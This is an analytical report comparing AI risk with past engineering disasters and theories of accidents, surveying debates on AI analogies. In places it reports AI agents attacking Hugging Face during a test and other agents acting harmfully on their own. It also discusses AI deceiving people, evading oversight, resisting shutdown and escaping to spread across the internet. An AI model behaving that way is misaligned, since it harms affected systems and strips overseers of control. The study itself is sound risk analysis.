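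Of the ways AI systems surprise users, errors on easy tasks are the hardest to find a parallel for in engineered products. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a bicycle, and engineers rely on this when they test a structure under a heavy load. The Chernobyl reactor was an exception because it was most dangerous at low power, but physicists could explain why and calculate where the danger lay. A user who has watched a model solve a hard problem has no similar way to calculate whether it will fail on an easier one.

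## What the engineering cases share and where they differ

The engineering failures described so far range from a rocket that broke up on its first flight to a mineral that kills people decades after they breathe it in. People who compare AI with such failures often treat them as one kind of thing. The table includes only failures, so it leaves out Chicago Pile-1, which worked.

| Case | Assumption that broke | Who knew of the hazard | What users saw | First use to failure | Repair |
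|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Lithium-7 would be inert | Nobody | Nothing until debris fell | The first firing | Evacuation of three atolls |
| Comet | A cabin that withstood twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue | Nobody | Nothing | 20 months | Fatigue tests on unused cabins |
| Therac-25 | Software could replace interlocks | Nobody at first, though the maker soon had reports of overdoses | An obscure error code and an underdose | About two years at Tyler | Hardware that stops the beam |
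| Ariane 5 | A number would fit in 16 bits | Nobody | Nothing | 37 seconds | Changes to the software and its response to errors |
| Challenger | Gas pressure would seal the joint | Engineers and managers | Nothing | Nearly 5 years | Redesigned boosters |
| Chernobyl | A shutdown always weakens the reaction | The designers | No alarm for the low rod margin | Over 2 years | Altered rods, extra absorbers |
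| 737 MAX | Pilots would correct a fault within seconds | Some Boeing staff | Several alarms, none naming MCAS | About 17 months | Software that compares both sensors |
| Asbestos | Light exposure was harmless | Makers knew of lung scarring, but nobody knew of mesothelioma until about 1960 | Nothing for decades | Often 30 years or more | Bans and removal |

In all eight cases the users saw nothing wrong or saw something misleading, which is partly true by definition because all eight involve hidden hazards. The cases differ much more in what the makers knew. Nobody had identified the hazard in Castle Bravo, the Comet or Ariane 5, whereas people inside the organisations knew about the hazards of the shuttle's seals, Chernobyl's control rods and MCAS. The makers of the Therac-25 and of asbestos products learned of harm while the products were in use and carried on.

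How much people knew also depended on how long they had used the product. Bravo and Ariane 5 failed on first use, before anyone could learn from experience. The shuttle flew for years with burned seals, but the Comet carried passengers for 20 months without any warning that anyone recognised. Safe use gives people a chance to find a hazard, but they may not find it.

Several of the assumptions concerned something outside the part that failed, such as the new rocket's trajectory or the pilots' reactions. Once investigators understood the cause, engineers could usually correct the product with existing techniques. Asbestos was the main exception, because nobody could make the fibres harmless.

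### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after studying the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, to which Hinton compared the attack on Hugging Face. The reactor's cooling water was under high pressure to keep it from boiling, and a tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure. The findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explain how a stuck valve led to a ruined reactor:

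1. The pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened as it should. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.
2. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.
3. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The water level there rose although the reactor was losing water.
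4. The operators had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling up. They therefore cut the emergency water supply, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
5. The water no longer covered the core, which overheated and was badly damaged.

Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

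Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, classifies systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a valve, a light and a rising water level together made a leak look like too much water. The second is tight coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a patient-safety site, explains that a tightly coupled process has to finish within a certain time once started, which leaves little time to work out what is wrong.

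A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, because the failure of one part quickly brings down others, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. Perrow describes a university as complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. He considers accidents inevitable in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants. He calls these accidents "normal" because he sees them as part of the system's nature, even if they are rare.

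Perrow also argues that extra safeguards make a system more complex and can cause new kinds of accident. The misleading light at Three Mile Island is an example. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it was installed after the relief valve stuck open at the same plant a year earlier. But other safeguards worked. About 500,000 times as much radioactive iodine stayed in the reactor's cooling system as escaped from the plant. The commission also found that, even with the valve open, the emergency water would have prevented the damage to the core if the operators had left it running.

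The accident was also less of a surprise than Perrow's theory might suggest. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake with the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9 percent power and they isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in a memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility also saw the danger. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

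### Hazards that people knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that most such disasters were not freak accidents. On their account, people knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart. They draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

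| Lesson | Past example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives work against safety | 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto them |
| Permanent rush erodes safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies talk of a race and release unfinished products |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
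| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and models that check other models |
| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's test car | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank is an unusually clear case of the fourth lesson. The bank's own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger it. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. Interest rates then rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change.

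A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that developers use to compare models. Kroll and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but point out that they measure the model, whereas harm also depends on how people use it. They cite a system that helped American hospitals decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of patients' treatment to measure how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers were concerned about bias, but a test of how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

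The paper's AI examples are plausible, but most are short descriptions of an industry, and only internal records could show how a particular company makes decisions. Kroll and colleagues also overstate one of their cases. They write that investigators found that Chernobyl's operators did not depart from procedure, but even in the revised findings, the operators let the rod margin fall too low.

They disagree with Perrow less than their opening suggests. Their fifth lesson, that parts can each work as intended and still cause a disaster together, comes largely from him. The main disagreement is about whether someone could have prevented these accidents by acting on what people already knew.

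### Running dangerous systems safely

Research on "high-reliability organisations" gives more reason for optimism. Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations tend to investigate small irregularities, value maintenance as much as new features, and learn from mistakes without looking first for someone to blame. Their staff can also question a senior colleague when safety requires it.

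Perrow replies that a complex, tightly coupled system has contradictory requirements. People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but the system also needs central control because one part can quickly affect the rest. Giving junior employees the right to stop an operation partly resolves this conflict, provided managers have agreed in advance to accept the delay. Perrow also accepts that people can change the system itself. For example, better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

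Kroll and colleagues give a software example, site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. A service that has to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up this allowance, called an error budget, it stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule the limit, but the process is deliberately difficult. The example shows that software companies can set a limit and respect it, though it helps that customers notice an outage immediately and the company loses money. Kroll and colleagues think regulation has to provide the pressure to respect limits when safety and profit conflict.

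### Which cases fit which view

The following classification is this report's own. Ariane 5 fits Perrow's theory well, because both navigation units worked as specified but together left the rocket without guidance, far too quickly for anyone to intervene. Challenger fits Kroll and colleagues' account better. A single part failed, and damage to it had been familiar for years, which is why Vaughan used the case to explain the normalization of deviance. The 737 MAX is also mostly a case of known hazards, although its pilots faced a confusing set of alarms, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

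Chernobyl supports both Perrow's theory and the view that accidents come from neglecting known hazards. Steam, xenon and control rods interacted within seconds, and the designers already knew the rods were hazardous. The Therac-25 accidents began with faults that nobody had noticed, but later ones followed ignored warnings. Perrow's theory does not apply to asbestos, which is hardly a system. Lung scarring was the only asbestos hazard known from early on.

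Neither theory explains Bravo or the Comet well. In both cases, a physical process behaved in a way nobody had foreseen, and there was no complicated interaction or ignored warning. High-reliability practices would have been more useful at NASA and Boeing, where staff had already noticed something wrong, than at the first launch of Ariane 5.

Both theories are hard to disprove. If a complex system runs safely for 40 years, Perrow can answer that he never expected accidents to be frequent. After a disaster in a large organisation, investigators will often find in its files that someone had warned of something similar, which appears to confirm Kroll and colleagues' view. To judge how much weight that warning deserved, investigators would also need to examine the warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

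### The problem with studying only disasters

People usually study these cases because they ended badly. This is called selection by outcome, and it can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and investigators find that managers ignored a warning in 8 of the 10. Whether ignoring warnings is dangerous depends on the other 990 projects, which nobody has investigated. Two invented possibilities show the difference:

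| | Managers ignored warnings on 400 projects | Managers ignored warnings on 800 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters where they ignored a warning | 8 of 400 (2%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Disasters where they did not | 2 of 600 (0.3%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

Studying only disasters can't show whether ignoring warnings makes them more likely. Suppose ten of 1,000 projects ended in disaster, and managers had ignored warnings on eight of those ten. If managers ignored warnings on 400 of the 1,000 projects, disaster was six times as likely on those projects as on the rest. If they ignored warnings on 800, disaster was equally likely in both groups. The ten disasters look the same in either case. NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before Challenger's launch, when they looked for an effect of temperature only among the flights with damaged seals.

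Research on high-reliability organisations can have the opposite bias, because it starts from organisations with good records. Some of them may have been lucky, and organisations that followed the same practices but had accidents would not appear in the sample. Neither bias prevents investigators from finding the cause of a single accident, because they rely on wreckage and tests.

### Bridges that failed after a long run of success

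In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and noticed a pattern in some of the most famous bridge failures. Brady explains in *The 30 year failure cycle* that each involved an established type of bridge. In early examples of the type, some factor had little effect on strength or stability. As engineers built larger or more slender versions, that factor became decisive, and by then they had forgotten the limits of their design method.

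The best-known example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States, which collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind in 1940. Nineteenth-century engineers had seen wind destroy suspension bridges, so they stiffened the decks of later ones. This worked so well that their successors stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. Several other suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, but the designer did not take this as a reason to change his plans.

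Past success also influenced the approval of the Dee Bridge in Britain, which collapsed in 1847. According to the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the government's inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to work. Mulloy made the same kind of argument when he cited the shuttle's 24 successful flights. Ariane 5 fits Sibly and Walker's explanation even more closely, since the horizontal velocity had been harmless on the smaller Ariane 4.

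Sibly and Walker also observed that the failures came about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. They suggested that one generation of engineers might not pass on its knowledge to the next, but offered the interval only as "a point for discussion". In the early 1990s Petroski used the interval to speculate that another type of bridge, probably the cable-stayed bridge, would suffer a major failure around 2000.

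No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed in this way by 2004. Petroski proposed instead that two new footbridges had fulfilled the forecast. One in Paris swayed when it opened in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London closed three days after it opened in 2000. People push slightly sideways with each step. When the bridges began to move, the crowds fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this date "might still be in the range". According to Brady, he later excluded the collapse because undersized steel plates had caused it.

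The footbridges are good evidence for Sibly and Walker's explanation, because their designers had overlooked a force that did not matter on earlier bridges. They are weak evidence for the 30-year cycle, because a forecast that either a collapse or a wobble can fulfil, several years early or late, is hard to get wrong. It is also easy to pick out evenly spaced failures from 143 accidents. Petroski acknowledged that the pattern might be a coincidence and suggested testing it again around 2030.

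### The Citicorp tower: a hazard found in time

In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier concluded that the new Citicorp tower in New York, a 59-storey skyscraper he had designed, could collapse in a storm. The tower stood on four columns, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) traces his discovery of the danger to a student's phone call, which led him to check the effect of winds that strike a corner of the building. The city's building code did not require this check. He found that these winds increased the force in some of the diagonal braces by 40 percent.

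LeMessurier had recently learned that the builder had bolted the braces together instead of welding them. The weight pressing each joint together offset part of the wind's pull, and the bolts had to resist only the rest. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40 percent, to 140, the load on the bolts rises by 160 percent, to 65. His team had also left out a safety factor that the rules for columns would have required.

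LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to destroy the Citicorp tower would come about once in 16 years. A 410-ton concrete block near the top reduced swaying and raised the interval to 55 years, but it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off. LeMessurier told the bank, and welders reinforced the joints at night. The public did not learn of the danger until 1995. *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (Marani, 2025), a review of a newer book about the tower, names two students who had independently raised the issue, Diane Hartley and Lee DeCarolis, and still describes the disaster as one that New York narrowly avoided.

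Later research casts doubt on this. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used modern wind-tunnel data to calculate the forces on a similar tower. It found that corner winds put 20 to 30 percent less force on the tower's legs than winds that struck a side directly. In *Blown Away*, an article from NIST, the US standards institute where the researchers worked, Duthinh concluded that the repairs were unnecessary if the real tower had been safe in direct winds. However, the calculation assumed open terrain, and the researchers did not have the original measurements.

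Duthinh later obtained those measurements, which took the neighbouring buildings into account. They also showed that direct winds had the stronger overturning effect. Duthinh's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* explains why LeMessurier could have thought otherwise. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two full-strength winds hitting adjacent sides at the same moment. The wind loads on the two sides do not peak together, but computers in 1978 could not calculate the force in every brace from moment to moment.

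This does not prove that the original tower was safe. Park and colleagues chose their model's dimensions to make it strong enough, and did not test the tower's actual bolted joints. The tower could still have needed repairs if the missing safety factor had left the bolts too weak for direct winds. LeMessurier also had good reason to act on the estimate he had, since waiting for better computers would have meant accepting a 1 in 16 chance of collapse every year.

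A hazard that someone finds in time is harder to study than a disaster. Investigators could examine the Comet's wreckage and find where it had cracked. The Citicorp tower is still standing, but it would be whether the welders saved it or it was never in danger, so its survival can't tell us which is true.

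## How well the comparison with AI holds

People use past engineering failures to support five claims about AI: that experts can miss a hazard, that a less understood technology will fail more, that a technical cause of past failures recurs in AI, that an organisational cause recurs, and that the public will react as it did before. The past failures support some of these claims much better than others. AI also differs from reactors and airliners in ways that can make a comparison too alarming or too reassuring.

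### Experts can miss a hazard

There is plenty of evidence that experts can overlook hazards. The designers of Castle Bravo and the Comet were highly skilled, and both groups missed something important. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists other products whose harm became clear only after years of use, including leaded petrol, radium, tobacco, thalidomide and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. It also lists Heartbleed, a flaw in a popular encryption library that went unnoticed for years, and asbestos, whose makers hid some of what they knew. Asbestos is therefore better evidence that harm can stay hidden from users than that experts can overlook it.

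The best example for people who make this comparison comes from AI itself, so it doesn't rely on analogy. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers who set out to attack KataGo found a weakness, and amateurs who knew about it could then beat the program consistently. KataGo's wins against strong players had not revealed the flaw, because those players did not know to exploit it.

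Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. Fermi, who later predicted the behaviour of Chicago Pile-1 so well, was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Many experts thought a program was years away from beating a Go champion when AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016.

The claim applies equally to a new drug or a new bridge, so it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than either. It is a good reason to test widely and release slowly, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

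### Does less understanding mean more failures?

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with nuclear power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear reactors rest on well-established theory, and engineers test the components to extremes.
2. Nuclear accidents still happen.
3. AI has no comprehensive theory, its developers do not understand its inner workings, and its industry standards are much less strict.
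4. AI accidents will therefore be hard to avoid, and organisations should also work to keep them from turning into catastrophes.

The conclusion that AI will fail more often than reactors also requires the premise that, all else being equal, failures become more common as understanding decreases.

Chernobyl is a poor example of a well-understood machine that failed. Physicists understood fission, but the reactor failed at low power, and its designers had not properly studied how it behaved in those conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues blame an ill-prepared night shift that mishandled a safety test, much as INSAG did in 1986 before largely revising its account in 1992. The revised account weakens their first premise, that even well-understood machines fail, but supports the missing one, that poorly understood machines are more likely to fail.

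The missing premise, that technologies fail more often when their makers understand them less, is still hard to establish. Medieval masons had no theory of stress, but they often made up for it with very thick walls. Engineers who understand a structure better may use that knowledge to make it lighter or faster, as de Havilland did with the Comet, and so lose some of the safety margin that earlier designs had. A proper test would rate many technologies, including ones that never caused a disaster, by how well their makers understood them, and compare how often each one failed per use. Hendrycks and colleagues do not attempt such a test.

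Their practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison with reactors. They point out that AI models are much less reliable than components such as gas tanks, which anyone can check by measuring the models' errors. If errors are common, it makes sense to design the surrounding system so that one error cannot spread.

### Where the mechanisms match

The best technical parallels concern the safeguards around a model. Any company that lets AI control something dangerous could repeat the mistake AECL and Uber made when they removed independent safeguards. The parallel with a nuclear chain reaction is much weaker, because nobody has found a quantity in AI that works like the multiplication factor.

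Some AI failures begin with an ordinary programming error. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A mistake this small could have occurred in the Therac-25's software, but here training built the mistake's effect into the model itself.

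The organisational parallel is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disasters happen even when competition is weak. They cite NASA's loss of Challenger, after the space race had largely ended, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. AI companies compete fiercely, so one might expect them to do worse. But Challenger doesn't show what happens without pressure, because NASA was under pressure even without a rival, as Mulloy's complaint about waiting until April suggests.

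Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence about AI companies is not proof, and confirming many of Kroll and colleagues' examples would require the companies' internal records.

### What the public does after a disaster

The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge considers a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible". He points to chatbots with easily bypassed safeguards as evidence that companies put sales ahead of caution.

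Engineers already knew hydrogen was dangerous when the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Britain had given up its passenger airships after the R101 crashed and burned in 1930. The Hindenburg's designers had planned to use helium, which does not burn, but the United States controlled the supply and would not export it. Engineers therefore learned little about hydrogen from the fire, though it shocked people who saw it on newsreels. This doesn't weaken a prediction about public reaction, because a hazard that experts have known about for years can still shock the public.

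Airships also had a competitor in aeroplanes, which were improving quickly, so passengers and investors could switch to them. Other technologies stayed in use after disasters. Airlines bought other jets after the Comet crashes, the space shuttle flew again in 1988, and the 737 MAX returned to service in 2020. Whether people abandon AI will probably depend on what they could use instead. For many tasks that would be the old way of working, which becomes harder to return to as experienced staff leave.

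flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* rejects the idea of a single future disaster, arguing that AI already does harm constantly. If that is right, the public may never react as it did in 1937, because there is no one event to film. Fake citations keep reaching the courts, for example, and lawyers still use chatbots.

### Parts that do not pursue goals

The engineering cases may be too reassuring because an AI agent, unlike a rubber seal or a steel beam, pursues goals, at least in the sense that it can search for a way past a barrier. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this limit, since they use Challenger and Chernobyl to illustrate accidents in organisations and treat AI systems that deceive people or seek power as a separate source of risk.

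However, present systems may not be capable enough for this difference to be catastrophic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios notes that some agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways.

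Many of the AI failures described earlier, such as the fake citations and the Tempe crash, did not involve a system looking for a way around a barrier, so the engineering cases apply well to them. For agents that do look for a way around barriers, the author suggests computer security as a better source of comparisons. Security engineers assume that an intelligent opponent will look for the weakest point, so they do not rely on estimates of how often a lock fails by accident.

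### Patches and identical copies

An AI company can often correct a model on its own servers for all users at once, whereas owners of faulty aircraft have to wait for engineers to repair each one. This is probably the strongest reason to expect faults in AI to do less damage than faults in older machines.

Identical copies of an AI model share the same flaws. Comet cabins built to the same drawings lasted for very different numbers of flights, so one might crack long before the rest and serve as a warning. Copies of a model, by contrast, do not wear out at different rates, so a prompt that makes one copy reveal private files may work on every copy the day it is discovered. A developer that controls the copies can still limit the harm by finding the flaw first, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a stolen or leaked model could spread beyond its developer's reach.

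A patch can also go wrong. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander designed to receive software updates by radio. After six years on Mars, its battery was weakening, so in November 1982 engineers sent an update to change how it discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so Viking 1 could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

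### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to support a broader argument that he and Soares also make in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually improve a product by learning from its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure of a superhuman AI could kill everyone. In his review of the book, Adler describes one way this could happen. The AI could break out of its developers' computers and spread across the internet, after which nobody could unplug it.

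Yudkowsky does not claim that developers can learn nothing beforehand. His point is that what they learn may not be enough, and he gives two examples:

- NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days before contact was lost, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months in weightlessness.
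- France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, using the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. The Germans crossed faster than the French could respond, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader quoted several other AI safety researchers who had objected to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano expected developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks thought AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith wrote that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Yudkowsky's defenders replied that these objections miss the point, because he is asking whether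 people will learn enough.

The disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's examples of space probes and forts can't settle this because they don't measure it. A single attempt can also succeed. One reader noted that the German attack through the Ardennes was a single attempt, and it worked. Viking 1 itself landed successfully and ran for six years. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA prepared with extreme caution and that AI companies come nowhere near its standard, but that claim about the companies needs its own evidence.

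Another reader restated the problem as one of control, comparing how fast a system drifts off course with how fast people notice and correct it. People lost the ability to correct Viking 1 all at once, and nobody detected Mars Observer's drift. This version is more useful because people can partly measure these speeds in AI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

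### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect a much slower process. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people will have time to correct its faults. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on this work, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He says there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks, "but we're on track". He wants governments to make society more resilient and help people adopt AI.

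According to a review in Jotwell, a journal for legal scholars, the reviewed paper argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly because people have to change how they work, which buying more computer chips cannot speed up. The paper also calls it premature to pass laws against catastrophic harm from future AI, because such laws would probably address the wrong problems. It compares this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

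*AI is not normal technology* objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because even if AI's early effects arrive gradually, later ones may not. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, arguing that defences have to keep up with what adversaries can do with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption gives protection is strongest for harms that grow with the number of users and show up quickly, such as fake citations or faulty code. Gradual spread did not protect people from asbestos, because the harm took even longer to appear. Slow adoption also gives little protection from what happens inside an AI company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.

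### Do analogies take the place of models?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies in debates about AI risk. He thought analogies give the impression that there is a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave when none exists. People can also choose an analogy to suit a conclusion. For example, comparing raising an AI to raising a chimpanzee suggests that the AI may turn on its owner, while comparing it to raising a golden retriever suggests the opposite. Barnett saw no strong reason to prefer the chimpanzee.

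He accepted that analogies can explain or illustrate an idea. They can also help estimate how often something happens, but for this he wanted people to search for all the relevant cases rather than pick those that fit.

Barnett's examples included aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons and corporations, but no past engineering failures. Investigators have explained the Comet and Ariane 5 failures in detail, so comparisons with them at least start from cases we understand. Barnett's complaint about selection still applies, because a speaker who cites Chernobyl could have cited lifts, which carry people safely every day. Critics of AI warnings make the related complaint that people who fear AI cite past disasters, but may respond to examples of safe technologies by saying that AI is unlike anything before.

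One reader pointed out that Barnett had described future AIs as "born directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage an illustration, not an argument. Another reader thought an explicit analogy is easier to criticise than one hidden behind a supposedly direct forecast. Others said that most people need something concrete, and suggested presenting two competing analogies and explaining which fits better.

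The most useful reply was that people should judge the point someone makes, not the thing they compare AI with. Physics textbooks, for example, compare electromagnetic fields with vibrating strings, and readers accept the comparison even though fields are not made of string. The reply agrees with Bartha's account of analogy, in which only differences that bear on the conclusion matter. Much of Barnett's objection still holds, because anyone arguing that a disaster is likely still has to explain how AI would cause it.

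### What surveys of analogies have found

Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI sorts 55 analogies for AI by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, or what side effects it has. He says the list is not exhaustive, and he does not measure how common each analogy is. None of the 55 is a particular engineering disaster. The closest is "complex adaptive system", which he associates with normal accidents.

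Maas focuses mainly on how an analogy affects law and policy. Calling AI a "product" makes product safety rules seem suitable, though they may miss risks that arise during development. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare them to an inspector who only takes measurements of each picture, a comparison that would favour the companies. Comparisons with asbestos also influenced early debates about nanotechnology.

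He warns that any one analogy can hide the alternatives, miss an important trait of the technology, or suggest one that it lacks. But he writes that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That standard is reasonable for a metaphor that directs attention to a problem, but too lenient for a comparison used to make a prediction, because the prediction can turn out to be false.

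*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a narrower set of comparisons more systematically. Hatz searched arXiv, the web and two academic databases for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and followed up their references. She found 43 works and divided them into four areas. The table gives an example from each.

| Area | Nuclear precedent | Lesson for AI |
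|---|---|---|
| Early development | The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control, which failed | Rivals will reject a plan that preserves one country's lead |
| Security strategy | Mutual assured destruction | The threat of attacks on AI infrastructure might deter a bid for dominance |
| International agreements | Control of uranium and plutonium | Computer chips may be easier to control than software |
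| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should show that risks stay below a set limit |

Most of these works are about weapons and diplomacy. Those on domestic safety, which are closest to the engineering cases, are relatively recent and generally optimistic.

Critics of the nuclear analogy stress that AI is mostly software, has many civilian uses, and is developed largely by private companies. Hatz agrees, but argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, identify failed policies to avoid, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can be useful.

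Her review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so she may have excluded authors who concluded that nuclear history had no lessons for AI. She also notes that historians have only one nuclear age to study and cannot observe what would have happened under different policies.

### Whether a metaphor changes people's views

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read a short report about crime in an invented city and suggest what to do about it. Some read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city, and others that it was a "virus" infecting it. The "beast" group was more likely to recommend policing and punishment. But as Maas notes, a smaller majority of the "virus" group recommended these too.

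Later results were mixed. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the report without a metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study and that researchers needed to account for this. The effect may be real, but it seems modest and dependent on how researchers measure it.

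The closest large study of AI is a survey, not an experiment. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They kept 11,790 answers and sorted them into 20 main metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They also used language models to estimate how human, warm and competent each answer made AI seem.

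People's metaphors and these ratings together accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in their trust in AI and 18 percent in their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less. However, participants chose their own metaphors, and someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason, so the study can't show that the metaphor caused the distrust.

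To learn whether talk of an "AI Chernobyl" changes opinions, researchers would have to assign comparisons to readers at random. They could give one group an article that compares AI to Chernobyl, a second group the same article with a comparison to air travel instead, and a third group the article with no comparison, then ask all three which policies they support. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

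### Testing one quotation

The author suggests four steps for judging how much a comparison supports: name the mechanism, show that it exists in AI, look for counter-cases, and state what would refute it. Wooldridge's warning is a good example. He told the Guardian that AI is a very promising technology, but "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be", and that the commercial pressure behind it is unbearable.

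1. **Name the mechanism.** Companies compete for customers, so they release a product too early, and it then fails in a way that more testing would have revealed. The Hindenburg is a poor example of this, since its operators already knew that hydrogen burns. The 737 MAX is a much better one. Boeing was competing with Airbus, and it did not test how pilots would respond to MCAS with all the other alarms going off.
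2. **Show it in AI.** Wooldridge cites safeguards that users can easily bypass. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but commercial pressure may not be the cause, because even a developer with plenty of time might not know how to make them reliable. Better evidence would be a company's records of a planned safety test that managers shortened to meet a release date.
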